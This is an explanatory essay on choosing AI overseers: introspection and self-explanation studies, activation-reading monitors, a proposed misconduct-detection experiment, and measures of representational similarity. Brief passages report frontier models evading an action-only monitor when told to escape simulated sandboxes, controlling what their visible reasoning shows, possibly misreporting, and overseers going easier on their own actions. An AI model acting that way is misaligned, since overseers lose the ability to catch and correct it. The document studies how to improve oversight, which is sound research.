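The argument builds on the privileged access hypothesis, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains using the example of hunger. People know they are hungry without watching themselves, while everyone else has to infer it from their faces or from what they say. For a language model, the outside observer is another model that has access only to the same text.

A correct self-report doesn't prove privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a model that could name its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. Other researchers found that the model's answer, which had looked like introspection, followed the style of the sentence and not the actual setting, so any reader could have made the same guess.

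A fair test therefore compares the model with another model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such tests with opposite results. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it predicted better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In the other, models made judgments such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and these matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

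An overseer is a separate copy or a different model, so the hypothesis doesn't cover it directly. It extends most easily to an exact copy. In most language models, the activations at each word depend only on the weights and the text up to that word, so a copy that reads the same text from the beginning computes the same activations as the original. If the copy's instructions come before the transcript, or if the overseer is a newer version of the model, its activations will differ somewhat. The case for a similar overseer assumes that the benefit fades gradually as the models become less similar, rather than disappearing as soon as the weights differ.

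### Training models to explain one another

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained explainer models to answer questions about a target model, using existing interpretability methods to determine the correct answers.

In the feature description task, the researchers took directions in the target's activations that respond to a particular kind of text, such as city names. They inserted each direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word and asked the explainer to describe the text that activates it. In activation patching, they ran the target on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what. In input ablation, they added a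 hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked the explainer how the target's answer would change without it.

The main target for feature description was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives scores out of 100 on features held out from training and on whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on. Similarity here means how closely the explainer's activations follow the target's along the target's own features.

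| Explainer | Similarity to target | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned activations | 54% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Explanations generally improved as the explaining model became more similar to the target, and greater size did not make up for being less similar. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than its smaller relatives, especially on whole activations. But the target had no clear advantage in explaining itself over Llama-3-8B, an earlier version with the same architecture and very similar training. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests a close relative can explain a model about as well as the model can explain itself. When Google's Gemma-2-9B was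 the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57, compared with 43 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The larger Llama's results also show that alignment between activations matters in itself. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so it needed a map to convert the target's activations into its own format. It scored 12.6 on whole activations when the map started out random, and 33.8 when Li and colleagues had first trained the map to align the two models' activations. A good map can therefore give a more distant model some of the advantage of a closely related one. Qwen had no such pretrained map. Its near-zero similarity also partly reflects the measure, which compares activations along fixed axes, so two models that hold the same information along different axes would score near zero too.

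On the other two tasks, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to explain itself and the other. The table shows how often their predictions were exactly right.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
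| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than another model did in all four comparisons. Reading the activations doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least for Qwen. When the researchers withheld the inserted activation in the patching task, Qwen still got 59.9% right about itself, more than Llama got right about Qwen with the activation.

These results depend on training. Before training, the two models were exactly right about themselves only 3% to 9% of the time. The related model, Llama, needed less data to improve. With under 1% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. But a developer that prompts a model from the same family to act as a monitor, without training it, should not expect the same advantage.

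### Explanations that predict behavior

A model's own account of its reasons could also help an overseer that never sees activations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such accounts contain real information. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question, for example about a patient of a different age. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

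gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
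|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than an outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. But the outside models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Part of the difference may come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which a developer could show to any overseer. The Gemma models do not write such reasoning, and their own explanations had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points.

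The comparison also leaves out sibling models, the most important case for choosing an overseer. Every substitute explanation came from a different family, so the results don't show whether a sibling would share the advantage. Self-explanations can also mislead badly, and depending on the model, 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and cited a principle of not intervening, but with the sexes swapped, it broke that principle and swerved into the men.

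### Studies that found no consistent advantage

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models a wider range of questions about their own behavior. Even strong models made simple mistakes. A misleading remark in a math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, yet both models predicted that the remark would make no difference.

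Training improved the predictions but did not consistently make models the best predictors of themselves. A Qwen model was better than Llama at predicting how likely an edit was to change Llama's answer. A self-advantage did appear between Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself. The large self-advantage on the input-ablation task may not carry over to more varied edits, because that task used one simple kind of hint.

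Training also improved predictions about behavior in real conversations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd model behavior and edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict how such edits would change their own behavior, which made the predictions much better, even on prompts from a new source. The researchers do not claim that this gain comes from privileged access. Showing that would require comparing it with the gain of a different model trained on the same results.

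Some apparent introspection may not require access to internal processing. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple classifier matched the models' performance using only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the model's layers process them.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) found better evidence of a link between a model and its explanations. They trained models to explain their earlier behavior while holding that behavior roughly steady. The behavior still drifted a little, and the explanations drifted with it. Where old and new behavior differed, the explanations matched the new behavior 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Swapping activations also tended to shift the answer and the explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89. This favors asking the model itself, because an overseer copied from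 an earlier version would not automatically keep up with later changes.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the literature, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider privileged access possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable. The evidence for it includes the finding that models can sometimes detect when researchers insert a concept into their activations. One reason for doubt is that standard benchmarks for putting activations into words can be solved without any access to the target's internals. Models also make up plausible reasons, contradict themselves when the wording of a question changes, and might deliberately misreport.

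### Tools that read activations

Overseers that read a model's activations have to be close to that model, because activations have no fixed meaning outside the model that produced them. An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, is a lightly fine-tuned version of the model it reads. A natural language autoencoder uses two fine-tuned copies of the model, one that describes an activation in English and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Barez and colleagues report that starting from a copy of the overseen model usually works better than starting from another model.

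However, the model that reads the resulting English and decides whether something is wrong need not be related to the model it checks. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether being related helps with this second job. Judges had to pick the true account of a conversation from a lineup that also included false versions, in which one or two claims had been changed. A gain of 0% meant that the autoencoder's description did not help the judge, and 100% meant that it made the judge perfect.

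A DeepSeek judge gained 12% from descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% from descriptions of Gemma-3-12B's. Qwen2.5-7B gained no more than DeepSeek when it was the judge, even though it had written the accounts in the lineup and the descriptions were of its own activations. DeepSeek's model is more capable, which could have offset a real benefit from a judge being related to the model it checks. But a much larger Qwen model did no better than DeepSeek either. It ranked the true account above 60.5% of the false ones, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek.

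Denamganaï also used the reconstructing half of each autoencoder as a judge, in case the two halves had developed a code that other models couldn't read. On Qwen's accounts, Qwen's half and Gemma's did equally well. On Gemma's accounts, Gemma's half gained 12 points more than Qwen's when the accounts were in their original wording, but 18 points less when they were paraphrased. Using a judge related to the describing model therefore gave no reliable advantage.

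The descriptions were also a poor source of evidence. The DeepSeek judge got 92% to 100% of its gain from reading the conversation itself. Another test was to determine whether a hint had caused a model's answer, which the transcript alone can't show. None of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned the hint, although a linear probe, which can itself make errors, could partly detect the hint's effect in the activations (AUCs from 0.72 to 0.87).

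Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that three kinds of activation-reading tools did not help an AI agent predict how an edit would change a model's behavior. The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide a particular behavior and others try to find it. Tools that help find planted behavior may therefore not help find misconduct that arises on its own.

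Anthropic already uses such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that fully accounting for a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

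Tools that read a model's activations are becoming more valuable as models change. AISI found in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, newer models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. If visible reasoning reveals less, activations may be the only remaining record of why a model acted. AISI adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

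### Practical reasons to stay in the family

A developer may choose one of its own models as the overseer, even if that model has no privileged access, partly for data security. The logs of the developer's internal agents can contain unreleased code, customer data and details of its next model, which it may not want to send to a competitor.

The developer also has more freedom with its own model than with another company's. It can fine-tune the model as a monitor, connect it to tools that read activations, and decide when to replace it. An outside company can change or withdraw its model at any time. Using its own model can also be cheaper, because the developer already has the hardware and software to run it and doesn't pay another company's profit margin.

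Capability matters most when a developer can't use competitors' models for security reasons, since the alternative to its own model is then an open model run on its own hardware. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested models as monitors and found that those that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms. Proprietary models were overrepresented among those with the best balance between the two errors, while open models tended to have a high rate of one or the other, with exceptions such as GLM-4.7. A leading developer's own model may therefore be the best monitor it can safely use.

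These are reasons to keep oversight in-house, and the overseer's similarity to the model it checks is a side effect. A developer could get most of the same benefits from a second model that it trained on different data, although few would pay for a second frontier model just to oversee the first. The reasons are much weaker for a business that rents its models, because an overseer from another family may cost it little extra if it can get Claude and GPT from the same cloud provider.

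### An experiment on misconduct

None of these studies shows that a related overseer catches more misconduct. They mostly concern ordinary behavior that the model had no reason to hide. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations stay as informative when a model is trying to obscure its reasoning.

A direct test would use capable models from two families, A and B, and have separate copies of each oversee both. Let D(A, B) be the share of B's misconduct that overseer A detects, with all overseers held to the same rate of false alarms. The benefit of closeness is then:

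½ × [D(A, A) − D(B, A) + D(B, B) − D(A, B)]

Each difference compares two overseers on the same misconduct, so it doesn't matter if one model's misconduct is harder to detect. If A is the better overseer overall, that raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out when the two are averaged. Suppose A detects 80% of its own family's misconduct and 76% of B's, while B detects 64% of A's and 68% of its own family's. The differences are 16 and -8 points, so closeness adds 4 points on average, yet A is still the better overseer for both families. A stronger overseer from another family can therefore do better even when closeness helps, which may be what happened when Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. In Li and colleagues' results, the same formula gives a benefit of about 16 points for input ablation and 8 for activation patching. Nobody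 has published the equivalent figure for misconduct.

The test should include siblings as well as exact copies, because a developer will often use an older or smaller model as the overseer. It also needs both planted misconduct, where the researchers know the truth, and real incidents, because the tools that did well in auditing games failed on natural behavior. Researchers would learn where any benefit comes from by running the test with actions alone, then with visible reasoning, then with descriptions of activations.

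The overseers should also explain what the model did and why, and judge separately whether it broke the rules. Otherwise an overseer's leniency could hide its better understanding, for example if it goes easier on actions it takes to be its own (self-attribution bias). If related overseers gave better explanations but flagged no more misconduct, a developer could have a related model explain what happened and an outside model decide whether to flag it.

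## How similarity between internal representations is measured

Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between Qwen's activations and Llama's, but they compared the two models along fixed axes. That method suits closely related models, but models from different families may have different numbers of activations per layer, and the tenth activation in one has no counterpart in the other. Researchers therefore compare how each model arranges the same inputs relative to one another.

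### Recording the activations

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared the internal representations of 23 open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. They first chose the texts to run through the models, called probe inputs. One set was 1,000 passages of general text, and others consisted of math problems or questions that test truthfulness. They then ran each text through each model and recorded the activations at the text's last token (a word or part of a word), which are usually the only ones that can reflect the whole text.

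This gives one matrix per layer, with a row for each text and a column for each activation. A model with 4,096 activations per layer that reads 1,000 texts produces a matrix of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Row 17 has to be the same text for both models, and likewise for every other row, but the columns don't have to match. The next step is to center the matrix by subtracting each column's average. An activation that is equally large for every text then has no effect, because it does not distinguish one text from another.

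Call the centered matrices X and Y. There are several ways to compare them, and they can give very different results.

### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older statistical method that looks for patterns present in both matrices. It takes a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns, and finds the weights that make the two sums as correlated as possible across the inputs. The result is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the matrix with fewer columns has none left. If that matrix has p columns, the usual similarity score is the average:

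(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Because the weights can take any values, rotating a model's activations, stretching some directions more than others, or applying any other invertible linear transformation doesn't change the score. There is a good argument for ignoring such changes, since adjusting the next layer's weights could undo them and leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

One drawback of CCA is that it gives a barely used direction as much weight as a dominant one. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a step to deal with this. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, first keeps only the directions in which each model's activations vary most, enough to account for 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and averages the correlations. The researchers consider many of the discarded directions to be noise. In one image classifier,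 the 25 most important directions that SVCCA found in a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

CCA has a more serious problem when there are few inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proved that a measure that ignores every reversible linear change can't tell representations apart once they have as many independent columns as there are inputs. Combinations of those columns can reproduce any pattern across the inputs, including every pattern in the other model. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 activations per text, CCA could give two unrelated models a perfect score.

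### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear version, which is by far the most common, is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. YᵀX is a table with one entry for each pairing of a Y column with an X column, and an entry is large when its two columns rise and fall together. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

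Linear CKA can also be derived in a more intuitive way. Each model gets a table with one row and one column per input, and each cell holds the dot product of the model's activations on two inputs. The dot product is large when the model represents the two inputs similarly and strongly negative when it represents them as opposites. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables, computed by multiplying matching cells, adding up the products, and dividing by the norm of each table.

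Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them more in one direction than another changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar dominant directions, which suggests that how much activations vary along a direction carries information. In their tests, CKA could match the corresponding layers of such networks, while the earlier measures could not.

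### Mutual nearest neighbors

Another measure, the mutual nearest neighbors score, compares only which inputs are close together in each model. For each input, it lists the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model, then calculates the fraction of those k inputs that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used k = 5 for language models.

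This score does not depend on how far away an input's neighbors are, or on how the model arranges everything else. If two well-separated groups of inputs move farther apart, the neighbor lists stay the same. A hybrid measure, CKNNA, calculates CKA using only pairs of inputs that are near neighbors in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives a formula for it.

| Measure | Unaffected by rotation? | By uniform scaling? | By stretching some directions more than others? |
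|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the 99% cut |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Yes | Yes | Only if the neighbor lists stay the same |

### An example with four inputs

Suppose the inputs are four sentences: a true one in English, a true one in French, a false one in English and a false one in French. The overseen model has one activation, which is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, so X = (1, 1, −1, −1). A candidate overseer has two activations. The first equals X, and the second is 1 for English and −1 for French, so Y has the columns (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). All the columns already average zero.

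The dot product of X with Y's first column is 4, and with the second column it is 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² is 16. ‖XᵀX‖ is 4. YᵀY has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖YᵀY‖ is √32, or about 5.66. Linear CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71. The score is below 1 because Y also represents the language.

Multiplying Y's second column by 3 enlarges the difference between languages without changing the information the overseer has. The diagonal of YᵀY becomes 4 and 36, the matrix's size rises to about 36.2, and CKA falls to 0.11. The canonical correlation is still 1, because Y's first column reproduces X exactly.

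The stretch also changes each sentence's nearest neighbor. In Y, sentences in the same language are 2 apart and sentences with the same truth value are 6 apart, so the nearest neighbor is now the sentence in the same language instead of the one with the same truth value, as it was in X. With k = 1, the overlap between the neighbor lists is therefore zero.

The table also includes another candidate, Z, with the single activation (1, 0, 0, −1). This activation differs between the true English sentence and the false French one but is 0 for the other two.

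| Candidate overseer | Linear CKA with X | Canonical correlation | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Y, second column × 3 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Y, second column × 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the third row, the language column accounts for just over 99% of Y's variance, so SVCCA discards the column that matches X and the score drops from 1 to 0. At a factor of 9, SVCCA would keep both columns and the score would still be 1.

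Different measures could therefore rank candidate overseers in opposite orders. The least similar candidate is the stretched Y according to CKA, but Z according to CCA. Y could be a bad choice. If the overseen model mistakes a false sentence for a true one and Y's first column contains the same error, an overseer that judges truth from that column will repeat it, despite a CKA of 0.11.

CCA has the opposite weakness. If Y has a third column, (1, −1, −1, 1), it can reproduce any centered pattern on four inputs, so its canonical correlation with any single-activation model will be 1, whether or not the two models have anything meaningful in common.

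### One number for a pair of models

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one language model corresponds to which layer of another, so Potter and colleagues calculated CKA for every pair of layers between two models. A 32-layer model and a 40-layer model give 1,280 scores.

The researchers' main summary was the average of the whole grid. A model compared with itself therefore scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. Microsoft's phi-4 scored 0.92 with itself, the highest of all the pairs. The researchers also tried matching each layer with the most similar layer in the other model and averaging those scores, which gives identical models a score of 1.

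Two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, had the lowest score of any pair by both methods, at 0.106 on the grid average and 0.288 on the best-match average. Pairs from the same family usually scored higher than other pairs, but a developer who relied on CKA to find a dissimilar overseer for the larger Gemma model would have picked the smaller one.

Matching each layer with its best counterpart has another problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that the highest of many scores tends to be high even if the models are unrelated, and that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 80-layer models have 6,400 pairs, 16 times as many as two 20-layer models. A deep candidate can therefore look more similar to the overseen model than a shallow one only because it has more layers.

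### Sensitivity to a few large directions

In the four-input example, CKA is 1/√(1 + s⁴) when the second column is scaled by s, so it falls quickly as s grows. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied this weakness in general in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They copied a set of activations and moved some of the copy's points in one direction. They proved that as the distance moved grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches a limit that is usually small, even though the moved points keep their positions relative to one another, as do the unmoved points.

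A single outlier can drastically reduce CKA, as happened when researchers moved one point far enough in an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures and compared the altered set with the original. They also moved a whole group of points in a way that did not affect how well a simple classifier could sort the images. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

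Adding copies of an activation has the same effect as stretching it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push linear CKA all the way towards zero, even when two networks compute the same function. In the example, nine copies of the language column would reduce CKA to 0.11, as multiplying that column by 3 did.

A high score can be misleading too. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and one with no training. The early layers of all three had high CKA, although they responded to very different visual features. Earlier research they cite found that removing low-variance directions from activations hardly changes CKA, even if it makes the activations much less useful for classification. This matters for oversight because a claim's truth may account for little of the variance in a model's activations,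 compared with the claim's topic, language or length.

Developers can also change CKA on purpose. Davari and colleagues retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs the same while changing the CKA scores between its layers to match chosen targets. They could make all the layers score as similar or all as different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They could also make the grid of scores between layers form arbitrary pictures. A developer could presumably use the same technique to make an overseer score as dissimilar to the model it checks without changing the overseer's judgments, although the experiment compared layers within one network.

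The researchers recommend using several measures, especially when nobody knows exactly how a model was trained, as with many open models. They do not want people to abandon CKA, and they note that some of these distortions may not arise in many applications. One large direction may also explain the low score for the two Gemma models, but Potter and colleagues did not test this.

### Bias when there are few inputs

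CKA between two unrelated models should be near zero, but it can be high if the models have many activations and read few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of unrelated random numbers with N rows and P₁ and P₂ columns:

CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √[(P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂)]

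If both matrices have P columns, this simplifies to P / (P + N + 1). For models with 4,096 activations per layer, it gives these values:

| Number of inputs | CKA expected from random numbers |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the bias is usually less severe. Potter and colleagues used 1,000 texts and still found scores as low as 0.106. But the bias differs between models, and a wide candidate may appear more similar to the overseen model than a narrow one.

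Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare image classifiers with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the brain's response to a different one. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for one type of brain scan and not at all for the other. A corrected version, debiased CKA, was zero for the shuffled recordings, as it should be. With the correct pairing, it showed a small similarity for the first type of scan and none for the second.

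Gröger and colleagues use shuffling to correct any similarity measure. They shuffle one model's rows many times and recalculate the score each time to see how high it can get by chance. They then set raw scores below a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, to zero and rescale the rest so that the maximum is still 1. If the threshold is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. When they report the highest score over many pairs of layers, they also take the highest score in each shuffle, which corrects for deeper models having more pairs to choose from.

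Mutual nearest neighbors needs less correction because its chance level doesn't depend on the models' width. With k neighbors and n inputs, that level is k / (n − 1), or about 1% for 10 neighbors and 1,000 inputs.

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, even when one learns from text and another from images. Gröger and colleagues found that most of this trend disappeared from CKA and similar measures after calibration, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbors remained. The claim that large models are converging, which would make a dissimilar overseer harder to find, therefore depends partly on how researchers measure similarity.

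### Dependence on the probe inputs

CKA also depends on the inputs given to the models. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries in a 2026 competition on representational similarity, argues that CKA mixes agreement about broad categories, such as dogs and cars, with agreement about individual inputs within a category. When the inputs cover many categories, the score mostly reflects agreement about categories, which nearly all competent models share.

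The competition asked entrants to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would differ most. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry, which used only dogs and their wild relatives. The reasoning was that each image's activations consist of its category's average plus a deviation, so if every image belongs to the same category, centering leaves only the deviations. Models differ more in these, with some grouping the dogs by texture and background and others by pose and outline. Average CKA across the models was about 0.45.

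That figure is lower than a random selection of dog pictures would give, because the entrants used a search algorithm to find images that reduced CKA. The competition's other task was to pick the 20 most similar models. The same team's winning set had an average CKA of 0.76 on a fixed set of images, according to *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*. The best group was a mixture of small convolutional networks, although the team had expected vision transformers to win because they share an architecture. Small models may be more similar because they have less room to develop representations of their own.

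A mixture of Python code, French news and algebra is a poor set of probe inputs for comparing candidate overseers. Any two good language models will separate these kinds of text, so the resulting high CKA is little evidence of whether they confuse the same true and false claims. It would be better to use many examples of the kind of material the overseer will check.

Similarity scores also depend on the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Pairs of models that were very similar or very dissimilar on average stayed that way across sets, but scores for pairs in the middle varied considerably. Candidate overseers with middling scores are therefore the hardest to rank. Potter and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. Scores based on general text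 and on grade-school math problems agreed less well than scores from other pairs of text sets.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measured similarity in a case where the right answer was known. It compared how speech models arranged vowels in 15 languages with the vowels' actual acoustic positions. Pretrained models matched the acoustics better than simple measurements of the sound spectrum did, by 0.055 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Choosing a different set of vowels of the same size changed this gap by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times its size. Changing the number of vowels made almost no difference, and CKA and two alternative measures all found a gap of similar size. The ranking of models still remained stable under these choices, but the ranking of languages did not.

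### What counts as a high score

A CKA of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Usama and Chang found that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models averaged only 0.612. Much of the similarity between two models can therefore come from their architecture and the input texts rather than from what they have learned. Some of the 0.864 may also be bias, because Usama and Chang used ordinary CKA on only 800 problems.

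Khaous and Wisniewski included reference points for interpreting their similarity scores. Trained speech and audio models scored 0.90, untrained networks with the same architectures 0.50, and a model trained only on images 0.33. A buyer could similarly include an untrained model and a known relative of the overseen model among the candidates. If an outside candidate scores about the same as the relative, the CKA result is no evidence that its representations are less similar to the overseen model's than the relative's are.

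A measure can also be good at recognizing which models belong to the same family. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), pairs of vision models from the same family had an average CKA 3.91 standard deviations above the average for other pairs. The gap was 2.96 for Procrustes alignment, which rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, and much smaller for CCA. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) likewise found that measures allowing more flexible matching were worse at telling families apart. Recognizing families is useful when a model's ancestry is undocumented, but it adds less when the buyer already knows which company made each model and wants to know which mistakes the models share.

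### The ReSi benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 similarity measures on models whose similarity they knew or could control. The benchmark covers language, images and graphs (networks of linked items), and includes 14 model architectures and seven datasets.

Two of the six tests check whether pairs of models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. The models in these tests differ only in their random starting point. Three other tests use groups of models deliberately trained in different ways. Some groups learned from partly random labels, some from data with planted shortcuts that gave away the answer, and some from altered copies of the data. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to models in the same group than to models in different groups. The last test checks whether the measure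 scores nearby layers of a model as more similar than distant ones.

No measure was best for all three types of data. Linear CKA ranked first for language but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares lists of nearest neighbors, was best for images. SVCCA did not stand out overall.

CKA did not score highest on every language test either. The table shows results for BERT, an older language model, after training to tell positive from negative film reviews. Higher scores are better in every row. The scores for accuracy, predictions and layers are correlations, and the others show how well each measure separated the groups.

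| Test | Linear CKA | SVCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Differences in individual predictions | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Planted shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The test of individual predictions most closely resembles choosing an overseer, and all three measures did moderately well on it. None of them reliably detected differences in accuracy. Jaccard was the best of the three at distinguishing models that relied on different shortcuts. This also matters for oversight, because an overseer that relies on the same misleading cue as the overseen model will probably make the same mistakes.

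These results may not carry over to real overseer candidates. The largest language model in the benchmark had 1.7 billion parameters, the tasks were simple classification, and the researchers used only the last layer before the output. The models in the prediction tests also shared an architecture and training data, so the tests don't show whether CKA predicts the behavior of models from different families.

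### Access to activations

All of these measures require activations, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. A business choosing between Claude and GPT as an overseer can't calculate CKA for either one. Anthropic and OpenAI can each calculate it for their own models but not for each other's.

Two developers could in principle compare their models' representations without sharing weights. CKA requires only a table, for each model, of the dot products between its activations for each pair of inputs, so the companies could agree on a set of texts, calculate their tables separately and exchange them. This would still reveal some information, because each table determines the model's activations for those texts up to a rotation. Customers would still depend on whatever scores the companies chose to publish. They can compare the models' answers themselves, for example with CAPA, Goel and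 colleagues' measure of how similar two models' mistakes are.

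## Whether similar representations lead to shared errors

Models with similar representations plausibly make the same mistakes, since a model computes its answers from its representations. But two models could also be similar because they have learned the same correct facts, in which case a similar overseer would be no worse than a dissimilar one.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are the shadows, and networks that learn from either are supposed to recover the same world behind them.

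Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar lists of which pictures were near neighbors. They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbor lists matched those of the vision models. They suggest that this happens because few representations work for many tasks at once, because larger models are more likely to find the best one, and because networks tend towards simple solutions.

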